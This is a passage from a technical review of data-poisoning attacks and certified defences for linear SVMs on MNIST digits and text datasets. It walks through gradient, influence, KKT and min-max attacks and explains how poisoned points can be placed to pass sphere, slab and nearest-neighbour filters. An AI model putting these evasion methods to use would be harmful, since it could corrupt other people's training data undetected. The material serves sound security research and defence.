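In a small example, C = 1 and the training set has 7s at (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) and a 1 at (−1, 0). The attacker copies the 7 at (0.5, 0) and labels the copy "1". After retraining, w = (1, 0) and b = 0. The points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) lie exactly on the margin, each with a coefficient of 0.5. The 7 at (0.5, 0) and its mislabelled copy are both error support vectors, each with a coefficient of 1. The attacker's only validation image is a 7 at (0.8, 1), and the attacker moves the copy straight up.

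| Position of the mislabelled copy | Weights w | Score of the validation 7 | Its hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| (0.5, 1) | (1, −1) | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| (0.5, 2) | (1, −0.75) | 0.05 | 0.95 |

By the time the copy reaches a height of 1, the classifier misclassifies the validation 7. Moving the copy 0.2 to the right would have achieved nothing, because that movement is parallel to the line between the two margin support vectors. Their coefficients would have risen from 0.5 to 0.6, exactly cancelling the movement's effect on w.

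The loss peaks at 1.42, when the copy's height is about 1.22. At that height the copy's own score reaches −1, so the SVM fits it as labelled, and it moves from the error group to the margin group. As the copy rises further, its coefficient and the damage both shrink. An attacker who extrapolated from the top three rows would expect a loss of 2.2 at a height of 2, but the true loss there is 0.95.

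The slope is thus valid only until a point changes group, and it is hard to calculate in advance how far the image can move before that happens. Biggio and colleagues therefore move it in tiny steps. They left finding the longest safe step to future work.

The method also works for curved boundaries. The attacker's point enters the equations only through its products with other points, and an SVM can replace these products with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. The paper gives the slopes for polynomial and Gaussian kernels, but the digit experiments use only the ordinary product, called the linear kernel.

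### Why one distant point can outweigh a hundred

For a point with a positive hinge loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights w is −yx, which has the same length as x however badly the SVM fits the point. One misclassified point at distance 100 from the origin therefore contributes as much to the total gradient as 100 misclassified points at distance 1 whose gradients all point the same way.

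To see the consequences, put 50 points labelled +1 at x = 1 and 50 points labelled −1 at x = −1. Let the SVM have C = 1, a single weight w and no offset. On these data it learns w = 1 and classifies everything correctly. Now add one point with the label −1 at x = R, far out on the positive side. Training minimises

½w² + 100 · max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 + Rw).

For w between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression is w − 100 + R. At R = 99, the solution is still w = 1 and the classifier gets every clean point right. At R = 100, the −100 and R terms cancel and the solution is w = 0, which gives every point a score of zero. At R = 101, w becomes slightly negative, and the classifier gets all 100 clean points wrong.

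The loss cannot grow without limit as the point moves outwards, because the SVM can always choose zero weights, with a penalty of C per training point, and so never chooses enormous ones. But a single point can make the classifier worthless long before the loss reaches that limit. Biggio and colleagues therefore halted their attack when the point moved too far from the training data. For their artificial two-dimensional data, they kept the point between −4 and 4 on each axis.

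Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, made this an explicit rule. Every feature has a lower and an upper limit, and if a step takes the point outside them, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. As a defence, they suggested replacing the hinge loss with one that levels off, such as the ramp loss, to limit the influence of any single point. Training then becomes non-convex and takes more computation.

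For the digits, the pixel limits cap this pull at 28. An image with 100 fully inked pixels has a length of 10, so no permitted image can pull even three times as hard. If a single image does great damage, the main reason must be that there are few other images to outweigh it.

### One poisoned image among 100

For each of three pairs of digits (7–1, 9–8 and 4–0), Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM with C = 1 on 100 images, used 500 for validation, and measured the error on all the MNIST test images of the two digits. In the runs they show, a single attack image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

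This range covers the three pairs together, and the paper shows the result for 7 against 1 only as a curve. If the range holds for that pair, the number of misread digits rose from between 43 and 108 to between 324 and 433, out of 2,163.

The other two attack images changed in much the same way as the 7 that came to resemble a 1. The lower part of the 9 grew rounder, like that of an 8, and the 4 gained noise around its outer edge that made it look more like a 0. *SVM Poisoning*, an undated re-implementation, reports a similar effect with 7s and 9s, where the attack added 9-like marks to a 7.

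The error was generally higher on the validation images than on the test images. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to the smaller validation sample. The attack also selected its image to raise the classifier's error on those 500 validation digits, which would also make the validation error higher.

Each run includes its own comparison with label flipping. Before the first step, the added image is simply a random digit with a false label, so the 2–5% at the start of the curves is the error that a random flip leaves behind. The rest of the increase comes from moving the image. (Here a flip means adding a mislabelled copy, not relabelling the original.)

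### From selected runs to averages

In a further experiment, the same researchers added several attack images one after another, all with the same false label, and averaged the results over many random training and validation sets. The error rose steadily with the number of attack images. It also varied widely between runs, which they attribute to the small size of both sets.

In 2014 Biggio and colleagues reported that, in the averaged runs, the attacker had to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach an error of 15–20%, whereas the single-image runs had reached it with 1%. The single-image figures were the best of five attempts from different starting images, while the averaged runs made only one attempt per image. A real attacker could also make five attempts and keep the one with the highest validation loss, so the better figure is legitimate. Without restarts, however, that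 much damage usually took about five images.

A few selected runs are enough to show that an ordinary SVM has no built-in protection against a well-chosen point, because one success proves that such a point exists. They don't establish how often one image would be enough, or how well the attack would work against a defender who examines the data. Anyone could look through 100 images in a few minutes and would notice a 7 that looked halfway to a 1. An automatic outlier filter would also make the attack harder, since the image would have to pass the filter and still do damage.

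Some of the same researchers later questioned whether calculating slopes is worth the effort. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) returned to the pairs 9–8 and 4–0, this time with 400 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test images, and averaged the results over five runs. They compared the 2012 attack with one that takes much less computation and needs neither the training set nor any retraining. The second attack blends several digits of one class into a new image, adjusts the blend until it lies where that class is densest, and adds it to the training set labelled as the other class.

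In a two-dimensional illustration, this rule puts the attack point far from the position that does the most damage. On the digits, however, the attack did about as well as the 2012 method with less computation, and sometimes better when C was 100 instead of 1. So precise optimisation contributes less to the damage to these small classifiers than the 2012 paper suggests. Cinà and colleagues also found that the SVMs were less robust at C = 100. A high C penalises badly fitted points heavily, so the SVM changes its boundary more to accommodate the false ones.

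### The same fraction of a larger training set

Lu and colleagues ran two attacks on the 1-versus-7 task with training sets of different sizes, keeping the poisoned images at 3% of the training set. They used the 2012 attack and the back-gradient attack, which *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced and which also works on neural networks. Both attacks became weaker as the training set grew, so results from 100 images may not carry over to larger sets.

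In a set of 100 images, 3% is three images, and in the full set it is 390. The attacks should have become much stronger as the training set grew if the number of poisoned images determined the damage, or stayed equally strong if the fraction did. They became weaker, so a 3% attack on a small set overstates the effect of a 3% attack on a large one. Lu and colleagues add that small training sets hide how much work is required by methods that produce poisoned images one by one. For the full set, such a method has to produce 130 times as many images as for the set of 100.

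A likely reason for the decline is the number of training images relative to the number of pixels. The SVM has 784 weights, and 100 images cannot determine them all. Even if all 100 were margin support vectors, the lines between them would cover at most 99 independent directions, and the attack image could still change w in the other 685. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) offers a similar explanation for the strength of an attack on a classifier trained on 800 MNIST images. However, *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a baseline attack on neural networks did more damage on larger training sets at every fixed poisoning percentage, using sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples.

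The 2012 method itself is also partly to blame, because much stronger attacks on the full set exist. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, ran it on all 13,007 images, again with no filter, and compared it with an attack of their own. Theirs begins by choosing a target, which is a classifier with a high error rate. It then looks for the image on which the current SVM's loss exceeds the target's by the largest amount, adds that image and retrains. With each repetition, the SVM moves closer to the target. The clean SVM had a test error of 1.1%, and the attacks raised it as follows:

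| Attack | Test error at 5% (650 images) | At 15% (1,951 images) | At 30% (3,902 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | 1.3% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Suya and colleagues | 3.8% | 11.4% | 15.7% |

With 650 poisoned images, the 2012 attack caused about four additional mistakes on the 2,163 test images. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this attack, because the 650 images were copies of about seven. The method was so slow on the full set that Suya and colleagues used each image it produced 100 times, and the computation still took three days. They could not measure how much the copying weakened the attack, because running it without copies was infeasible.

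An undefended SVM trained on the full set is still vulnerable to their own attack, but the attack needed a budget of 30% to push the error above 15%. The averaged runs on 100 images had reached that error with a budget of about 5%.

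## Worst-case bounds for a classifier that filters outliers

An attack that raises the error to 15.7% shows that this much damage is possible, but someone may later find a stronger attack. To know the worst case, a defender needs a bound that covers every possible attack within the budget.

### The malicious-noise limit

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li assumed that each training example is genuine with probability 1 − β and that otherwise an adversary with unlimited computing power chooses it. They proved the classical result that, under very weak conditions, a learner can guarantee an error below e only if β is less than e/(1 + e). Equivalently, no learner can guarantee an error below β/(1 − β), which at β = 3% is 0.03/0.97, or about 3.1%.

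The proof constructs two cases that the learner cannot tell apart, although the correct labels differ. A simplified version with digits uses 970 genuine images and 30 malicious ones. Of the genuine images, 940 are clear and 30 show the same ambiguous shape. The adversary contributes 30 more copies of that shape, labelled "1" if it is really a 7 and "7" if it is really a 1. In both cases the learner receives the same 940 clear images, plus 60 copies of the shape, half with each label. Any decision about the shape is wrong in one of the two cases, and the classifier then misreads 30 of every 970 genuine images, or 3.1%. (Kearns and Li use two ambiguous shapes because they measure the error on each class separately.) Because the proportions stay the same as the data grows, the limit holds for any sample size, as *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* notes.

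In the add-only game, β = ε/(1 + ε), so the limit β/(1 − β) equals ε. If the attacker adds 3%, for example, the limit is 3%.

This result applies to learners that must cope with every possible distribution of images, so it gives little information about any one dataset. The proof uses a distribution that favours the adversary, in which 3.1% of the genuine images have a shape whose class can't be inferred from the rest of the data. With real 1s and 7s, however, a linear classifier can learn how to read an odd-looking 7 from thousands of other 7s, so 30 mislabelled copies of it may have very little effect. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions Are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, proved that for some idealised distributions even the best possible attack on a linear classifier does limited harm.

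A particular training method can also do much worse than the limit. Koh and colleagues point out that a defender who could directly minimise the number of mistakes would add at most β/(1 − β) to the error on the clean training data. Suppose there are 970 clean and 30 poisoned images. The classifier that is best on the clean images makes at most 30 more mistakes on the mixture. The defender's classifier makes no more mistakes on the mixture than that one, so it makes at most 30 extra mistakes on the clean images. But minimising the number of mistakes is computationally hard, so the SVM minimises the hinge loss instead, which can be enormous for a single far-off point. A filter that rejects far-off points caps this loss.

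### The sphere and slab filters

Steinhardt and colleagues analysed a defender who removes outliers and then trains an SVM on what remains. Their filters use the centre μ_y of each class y, which is the average of all its images. Writing μ₋y for the centre of the other class, the *sphere* filter keeps a point (x, y) if

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y,

and the *slab* filter keeps it if

|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ₋y⟩| ≤ s_y.

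The sphere filter measures the straight-line distance from the image to the centre of its labelled class. The slab filter measures only how far the image lies from that centre along the line joining the two class centres. The thresholds r_y and s_y determine how strict the filters are. Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of thresholds that remove 30% of the data.

The sphere filter is weak on its own because images have so many pixels. If an ordinary 1 differs from the average 1 by 0.1 at each of the 784 pixels, it lies 2.8 from the centre, so the sphere's radius must be at least 2.8 to keep it. An attacker can then place an image the full 2.8 from the centre in the direction of the 7s, where no ordinary 1 lies. The slab filter blocks this move. With 1% poison, one attack by Koh and colleagues raised the error on the digits to 4% when it did not have to pass the slab filter, and had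 no appreciable effect when it did.

### Deriving the bound

The aim is to limit the test loss of the trained classifier for every possible choice of εn poisoned points. Write L(θ; S) for the total hinge loss of θ on a set S. The derivation by Steinhardt and colleagues first simplifies the problem in three steps:

1. Replace the test loss by the average loss on the clean training images, (1/n) L(θ; D_c). The two are close if there are many images and the weights are not too large.
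2. Add the loss on the poisoned points. The hinge loss is never negative, so this can only increase the total: (1/n) L(θ; D_c) ≤ (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p).
3. Assume that the filter leaves all the clean images in place, so that the defender trains on D_c and on whatever poison gets through.

The attacker now wants to maximise the same quantity that the defender minimises in training, which was not true of the test loss. The worst case is

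M = max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p).

Swapping max and min lets the attacker move second, which gives a number at least as large as M and much easier to compute. Once θ is fixed, the attacker's best option is to find the one feasible point with the highest loss and submit εn copies of it. Therefore

M ≤ min over θ of U(θ), where U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y).

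U(θ) is an upper bound on M for every θ, so the defender doesn't have to find the θ that minimises U, though a poor choice of θ gives a loose bound. The average hinge loss is never smaller than the error rate, so an upper bound on the loss is also an upper bound on the error rate.

### A small example

Take an SVM with a single weight w, no offset and no penalty on large weights. The clean data are 50 7s at x = 1 and 50 1s at x = −1. A sphere filter accepts any point within 1.5 of the centre of its labelled class, so a point labelled "7" must lie between −0.5 and 2.5. The attacker may add ten points, which makes ε = 0.1. When w is positive, the worst acceptable point is a "7" at −0.5, with a loss of 1 + 0.5w. (A "1" at 0.5 is equally bad.)

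| Weight w | Clean loss | Worst feasible loss | U(w) = clean + 0.1 × worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |

The lowest value of U is 0.15, at w = 1, so no attack with ten points can raise the average loss on the clean data above 0.15, or the error above 15%. Without the filter, the attacker could move the false 7 any distance to the left. The worst loss would then be infinite for every w except 0, leaving only the useless bound of 1.1 in the top row.

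If the attacker adds ten copies of the "7" at −0.5, the SVM still learns w = 1 and classifies all 100 clean points correctly. The entire loss of 0.15 comes from the poisoned points. The bound is loose because step 2 counts the loss on the poison as if it were harm to the defender. Koh and colleagues describe the same weakness in attacks that maximise the combined loss. With a small budget, such an attack may pick points that the model never fits, which raise the training loss but leave the test error low.

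### One algorithm for the bound and the attack

To minimise U, Steinhardt and colleagues use online learning, a method for making a series of choices when the cost of each becomes known only afterwards. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with θ = 0.
2. Find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current θ. For an SVM, this means making y⟨θ,x⟩ as small as possible within the sphere and the slab. It is a standard optimisation problem, solved once for each label.
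3. Use this point to compute U(θ), and keep the lowest value found so far, U*.
4. Add the point to the attack.
5. Change θ slightly, in the direction that reduces the clean loss plus ε times the loss on this point. If θ has become longer than a set limit ρ, shrink it.
6. Return to step 2 until the attack contains εn points.

For the digits at ε = 0.3, this takes 3,902 rounds. It produces an upper bound, U*, and 3,902 points that an attacker could submit. M is the highest loss that any attack can cause, so it is at least the loss from training the SVM on the clean data plus these points, and at most U*.

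The distance between them depends on the algorithm's *regret*, which is the total cost of the choices it made minus the total cost of the best single θ in hindsight. In each round the cost is U(θ), because the algorithm always uses the worst feasible point. The best single θ in hindsight is the one that fits the clean data and all the collected points best, which is exactly what the defender learns when trained on the attack. Its average cost is the training loss under the attack. Subtracting gives

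U* − (training loss under the attack) ≤ Regret(εn)/(εn).

With a suitable step size, the right-hand side shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(εn), so the two bounds nearly meet when there are thousands of poisoned points. No other attack can then produce a much higher training loss. This argument requires a convex loss, such as the hinge loss, and a filter that the attacker cannot influence.

### Why the certificate is approximate

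Steps 1 and 3 of the derivation are approximations, so the certificate holds only as far as they do. An attack could violate step 1 by making the SVM overfit, so that it does well on the clean training images and badly on new ones. Steinhardt and colleagues answer this with a theorem from statistics. With probability 1 − δ, the training and test losses differ by at most

ρR(√(4/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)))

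for every θ of length up to ρ at once, where R is the greatest length an image can have. The theorem therefore covers whatever θ the attacker brings about.

For datasets of this size, the theorem is too weak to justify step 1 by itself. With n = 13,007, δ = 5% and R = 10 (the length of an image with 100 fully inked pixels), the difference could be as large as 0.28ρ. Even for ρ = 1, that is several times larger than the losses in the digit experiments. In practice, the evidence for step 1 comes from the measured test losses.

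Step 3 is reasonable if the filter is not too strict. A filter that discards many unusual but genuine digits changes what the SVM learns even without an attack. Koh and colleagues add that an attacker might place points so that the filter discards especially useful clean images, though their attacks do not attempt this.

### Digits with a filter that knows the true centres

In their first experiments, Steinhardt and colleagues combined the sphere and slab filters into an oracle filter, which is given the true class centres. With 30% poison, the certified upper limit on the error was 7%, or about 151 of the 2,163 test images. No attack they tried raised the error above 4%, or about 87 images. The same budget had raised an undefended SVM's error to 15.7%.

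The loss from their own attack nearly matched the upper bound, as the theory predicts. Except at small budgets, the SVM also fitted the poisoned images almost perfectly, unlike in the small example above. Nearly all of the training loss therefore fell on clean images, and step 2 loosened the bound only slightly. Their explanation is that any image that passes both filters is easy to fit without fitting the rest of the data worse.

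The paper compared this attack with two others. One moved the poisoned images by gradient ascent, as the 2012 attack did, and seemed to get stuck in local optima. The other added copies of real digits with flipped labels, limited to those that would pass the filter, and was too weak. Testing only these two attacks would have made the filter look better than it is. Most of the points in the strongest attack clustered at one place on the edge of the feasible set.

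The 7% is far below the 30% that the malicious-noise limit gives for this budget. The two results are compatible because the digits are not a worst-case distribution and the oracle has information that the learner in Kearns and Li's proof lacks. The 7% is also somewhat pessimistic, because the attacker in these experiments could ignore the limits on pixel values.

### When the attacker can move the centres

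Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the experiment with a data-dependent filter, which finds the centre of each class by averaging all the images with that label, including the poisoned ones. A poisoned image can therefore shift the centre as well as the SVM's boundary.

The best attack no longer puts all its points in one place, but it needs at most four places. Each class has one point that the SVM fits badly, which causes the damage, and one that it fits with zero loss, which only moves the centre. More places would not help, because replacing two badly fitted points in the same class with their average leaves the centre and the total loss unchanged.

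The calculation then depends only on the products between seven vectors: the four attack points, the two clean centres and θ. For given proportions of the four points, semidefinite programming, a standard method, finds their best positions. To choose the proportions, Steinhardt and colleagues tried many at random and kept the best.

The resulting bounds are less reliable than those for the oracle. The upper and lower bounds may no longer meet, because combining two attacks that each pass the filter can produce one that doesn't. A random search can also miss the worst proportions, which would make the upper bound too low. Finally, the formula requires every poisoned point to pass the filter, so it leaves out an attacker who adds points that shift the filter's estimate of the centre before being discarded.

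The digits remained safe up to a budget of 5%, with a training loss of at most 0.12. At 30% they did not:

| Filter | Budget | Result on 1s and 7s |
|---|---|---|
| True centres | 30% | Error at most 4% in the attacks tried; certified limit 7% |
| Estimated centres | Up to 5% | Training loss at most 0.12 |
| Estimated centres | 30% | Error rose from 1% to 40%; test hinge loss rose from 0.03 to 0.69 |

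A training loss of 0.12 guarantees only that the error is at most 12%, so the guarantee with 5% poison is weaker than the oracle's guarantee with 30%. The attack with 30% poison caused about 865 errors on the 2,163 test images, or about 40%. A defender who minimised errors directly could not have had an error rate this high, since 30% poison can add at most 30 percentage points to the error on the clean training data.

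### The geometry of the failure

In the 30% attack, nearly all the poisoned points were at one place, far outside the region the filter would have accepted with the true centres. They pulled the centre of their labelled class towards themselves, which turned the line between the two centres and the slab with it, so the points ended up inside the slab.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose 50 clean 7s are centred on (1, 0) and 50 clean 1s on (−1, 0). The slab filter accepts values up to 2, and the sphere filter accepts distances up to 3. The attacker wants to plant points labelled "1" at (2, 3), on the far side of the 7s from the 1s.

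| Poisoned points at (2, 3) | Estimated centre of the 1s | Slab value (limit 2) | Distance (limit 3) | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, true centres known | (−1, 0) | 6.0 | 4.2 | No |
| 5, centres estimated | (−0.73, 0.27) | 4.0 | 3.9 | No |
| 30, centres estimated | (0.13, 1.13) | 0.5 | 2.7 | Yes |

With 30 points, the estimated centre of the 1s has moved up and to the right. The line from there to the centre of the 7s now runs diagonally, almost at right angles to the direction of the poisoned points. The slab filter measures only along this line, so it detects almost nothing unusual about them.

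The poison has a large effect on the SVM. If every clean digit sat at its class centre, the boundary with the widest margin would be vertical without the poison. With the poison, it becomes the diagonal through (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the SVM has to keep (2, 3) on the side of the 1s. The SVM then classifies a new 7 at (1, 1.5), above the diagonal, as a 1, and a new 1 at (−1, −1.5), below the diagonal, as a 7.

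The example also suggests why 5% poison is harmless and 30% is not. The smaller amount cannot move the centre of a class far enough for the filter to accept the poison. If all the poison carries one label, five points move the centre of that class 9% of the way towards themselves, and 30 points move it 38% of the way. The proportions are almost the same for the digits, where adding 650 images labelled "1" to the 6,742 real ones moves their centre 9% of the way, and adding 3,902 moves it 37%.

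### How realistic is the 40%?

An attacker might have trouble reproducing this result with real images. The semidefinite program computes the inner products of the attack points with the other vectors, then constructs points with those products, but it does not constrain pixel values to lie between 0 and 1. Suya, Zhang and colleagues count the 2017 experiments among those that generated invalid poisoned points.

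Koh and colleagues later tried a gradient attack at 30% that did respect the pixel limits. It raised the error by 1.1 percentage points when it treated the filter as fixed and by 7.5 points when it updated the filter as the attack progressed, compared with 39 points for the 2017 attack. They did not conclude that the digits are safer than the earlier result suggests, because they may have chosen the step size or starting points badly, or gradient methods may suit large budgets poorly. But the attack did much more damage when it allowed for the movement of the centres, which supports the account above.

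A defender can prevent this movement by computing the centres from a small set of trusted images. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes a defender who builds sphere and slab filters from clean initial data, and an attacker who knows the filters but cannot alter them. The trusted set can be small because the average of 100 images typically lies about a tenth as far from the true centre as a single image does. Getting trusted images can still be expensive or impossible, as Koh and colleagues note, and a defender with a great many of them could train on those alone. The attacker might also manage to plant something in the trusted set.

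### Attacks and models outside the bound

The bound requires that training finds the θ with the lowest loss, which is realistic for an SVM because its loss is convex. For a neural network, Steinhardt and colleagues warn that an attacker could try to steer training into a bad local minimum, and the upper bound would no longer be valid. Their algorithm could still be useful for generating attacks. Sosnin and colleagues later obtained limits for neural networks by tracking the range of values that each weight could reach during training. These ranges can be much wider than an attacker could achieve, so an attack may not exist even when the method gives no guarantee.

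The bound also does not cover targeted attacks, because it limits only the average loss. A certified error of 7% allows any 151 test images to be misclassified. Protecting a particular image requires a guarantee about the prediction for that image.

The bound also assumes that the attacker chooses all the poison before training starts. Many systems keep learning from new data, so an attacker can watch the model and adjust. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. In their model, each new example is poisoned with a fixed probability, and the attacker chooses the poison after seeing everything the model has learned so far. They derived upper limits on the average long-run damage and showed how to compute these limits for mean estimation and linear classifiers.

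U(θ) includes the loss on the clean data, so calculating it requires a clean dataset. A defender who has only the mixed data cannot use the method to certify a finished classifier. Steinhardt and colleagues say they intend it for the design stage. A developer of image classifiers would test a filter on several known clean datasets and, if it performed well, have more confidence in using it on new data. That confidence depends on the new data resembling the old. The same paper's results on a set of film reviews are a reason for caution, because 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even though the filter used the true centres.

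## Why the same budget harms some datasets and not the digits

Poisoning 3% of the data harmed the film-review classifier far more than 30% harmed the digit classifier. Both tests used the same kind of classifier and the same type of filter, so the difference must come from the data.

Steinhardt and colleagues ran their 2017 experiments on four datasets, and Koh and colleagues used the same four. *Dogfish* contains photographs of dogs and fish. A neural network called Inception-v3 turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers, which the SVM receives instead of the pixels. *Enron* is a collection of emails, about 30% of them spam. *IMDB* is the set of film reviews, which the classifier sorts into favourable and unfavourable. For the emails and reviews, each feature is the number of times a particular word occurs.

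| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Features | Clean error | Valid feature values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 2,163 | 784 | 0.7% | Between 0 and 1 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 600 | 2,048 | 1.3% | Any number |
| Enron | 4,137 | 1,035 | 5,116 | 2.9% | Whole numbers from 0 up |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | Whole numbers from 0 up |

The digits have about 17 training examples for every feature. The other three datasets have fewer than one.

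Steinhardt and colleagues attribute IMDB's weakness to its high dimension and its many irrelevant words, which enlarge the feasible set without moving the two class centres further apart. High dimension also requires a wider sphere filter. An example that differs from its class centre by 0.1 on every feature lies 2.8 away with the digits' 784 features, but 30 away with IMDB's 89,527. The slab filter restricts movement along only one of those directions.

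Dogfish behaved much like the digits in these experiments. When the filter used the true centres, no attack raised the error above 4%, even at 30% poison, and the certified limit was 10%. When the filter had to estimate the centres, a 30% attack raised the error from 1% to 22%.

### Five filters and one score

Koh and colleagues scored each attack by the lowest test error it reached against any of their five filters. All five filters worked from the clean and poisoned data combined.

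| Filter | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Sphere | Examples far from the centre of their class |
| Slab | Examples far from that centre along the line joining the two centres |
| Loss | Examples that an SVM trained on all the data fits badly |
| Singular-value | Examples that stick out of the few directions that capture 95% of the data's total squared length |
| Nearest-neighbour | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

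The nearest-neighbour, singular-value and loss filters are sensitive to small groups of points, which an attacker can exploit by placing the poison in a tight cluster. Each poisoned point's nearest neighbours are then poisoned too. The cluster may also define one of the main directions in the data, and the SVM is more likely to fit it because fitting one of its points means fitting the rest.

The sphere and slab filters depend on class averages, which 3% poison can hardly change. To get past the filters, the attacker searches only for damaging points that fall within their limits.

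### Why two distinct points suffice

Clustering can be effective because the most damaging attacks do not need many different points. Koh and colleagues proved that if the feasible set for each class is fixed and convex (meaning the average of two permitted points is also permitted), any weights an attacker can make a two-class SVM learn are also attainable with just two distinct points, one per class. The attacker submits many copies of each, but no more points in total than in the original attack.

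The proof uses the formula for the SVM's weights, a sum in which each training point contributes its label times its features, multiplied by a coefficient between 0 and 1. Replacing all the contributing poisoned points labelled "7" with copies of their weighted average leaves the sum unchanged. The average is feasible because the feasible set is convex. It lies on or inside the margin because its score is the weighted average of their scores, so the copies can contribute as the original points did. The same replacement works for the points labelled "1".

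An attacker has to round the required number of copies if it is a fraction. The theorem also assumes that the filters stay fixed, but they shift when the poison changes, although a more concentrated attack usually makes the poison look more normal. Adding a little random noise to each copy would defeat a defender who deletes exact duplicates. For an SVM with k classes, k(k − 1) distinct points suffice, or 90 for all ten digits.

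### Three ways to find the points

The *influence* attack is a form of gradient ascent, like the 2012 attack on undefended SVMs. After each step, it returns the poisoned point to the nearest feasible position. Earlier versions moved every poisoned point separately, but this one needs to move only two, which saves time and keeps the poison concentrated.

The *KKT* attack divides the work differently. The attacker first picks decoy weights, which have a high test error but fit the clean training data fairly well. To find candidates, Koh and colleagues added label-flipped copies of some test examples to the clean data and trained an SVM on the mixture. The attacker then looks for poison that would make the defender learn the decoy weights θ. At θ, the clean data and the penalty on large weights pull the SVM away, and the poison has to pull back equally hard:

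g + λθ = ε₊x₊ − ε₋x₋.

Here g is the average gradient of the hinge loss on the clean data, x₊ and x₋ are the two poisoned points, and ε₊ and ε₋ are their shares of the budget. Once the attacker fixes those shares, finding the closest match is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. On Enron, the KKT attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds, whereas the influence attack took 286 minutes.

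The *min-max* attack builds on the 2017 algorithm, which is weak at small budgets because it picks points the SVM never fits. The loss filter removes such points, so Koh and colleagues required every poisoned point to have a low loss under the decoy weights. Against the loss filter on Enron, the older algorithm reached 10.0% error and the new version reached 23.7%.

An email cannot contain a word 0.3 times, so the attacks on text round such a value up to 1 with probability 30% and down to 0 otherwise. Rounding can push a point outside the sphere, so the attacker limits the expected squared distance after rounding.

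### Results at the same budget

With 3% poison, the weakest results over the five filters were as follows:

| Dataset | Clean error | Influence | KKT | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s and 7s | 0.7% | No appreciable change | Not run | Not run |
| Dogfish | 1.3% | 8% | Not run | Not run |
| Enron | 2.9% | 18.3% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | 11.9% | Too slow to run | 27.8% | 29.2% |

The influence attack reached 21% error on Enron when it updated its estimate of the filters as it went along. With 1% poison, or only 41 emails, it raised the error from 3% to 13%.

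The IMDB figure is higher than the 2017 figure of 23%. The 2017 filter used the true centres and was probably stricter, which may account for part of the increase.

Koh and colleagues tested only the influence attack on the digits and Dogfish, and it was the weakest of the three attacks on Enron. They concentrated on the text datasets because the 2017 bounds had already shown that the image datasets had some protection. Those bounds still allow considerable damage to the digits at this budget, so a later comparison that tried all three types of attack on the digits provides better evidence.

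At 1% poison, the slab filter protected the digits and held the error on Dogfish to 5% instead of 8%. The nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters added almost no protection on any dataset, because concentrated poison passed through them.

### Is overfitting to blame?

On Enron, a stronger penalty on large weights generally increased the poisoned SVM's error when the defender used the sphere filter. Koh and colleagues varied the penalty λ from 0.009 to 0.9, while the attacker continued to assume 0.09. A heavily penalised SVM has less freedom to fit the poison and the clean emails at once, so it fits the clean emails less well. If the attack relied on overfitting, which is easy on Enron and IMDB because they have more features than training examples, a stronger penalty should have reduced the error.

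This result suggests that the extra features in high-dimensional data still help the attacker by widening the choice of poisoned points, as Steinhardt and colleagues had argued. Koh and colleagues suspected that poor separation between the classes also mattered, but they left open what makes a dataset easy to attack.

### Seven datasets without a filter

Suya and colleagues studied that question in 2023. They removed the filters to see how vulnerable each dataset was by itself, and ran the influence, KKT and min-max attacks along with their own model-targeted attack. They added two pairs of digits, 6 against 9 and 4 against 9, and *Adult*, a dataset of personal records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They also made a version of Enron without the 3% of emails closest to the SVM's boundary.

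The explanation uses three measures of the clean SVM's scores. *Separation* is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. *Size* is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that any valid input could get. When each pixel may vary from 0 to 1, size equals the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase at 3% poison | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
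|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Each increase is from the best attack on that dataset. The attacks did about equally well on any given dataset, so the choice of attack mattered much less than the choice of dataset.

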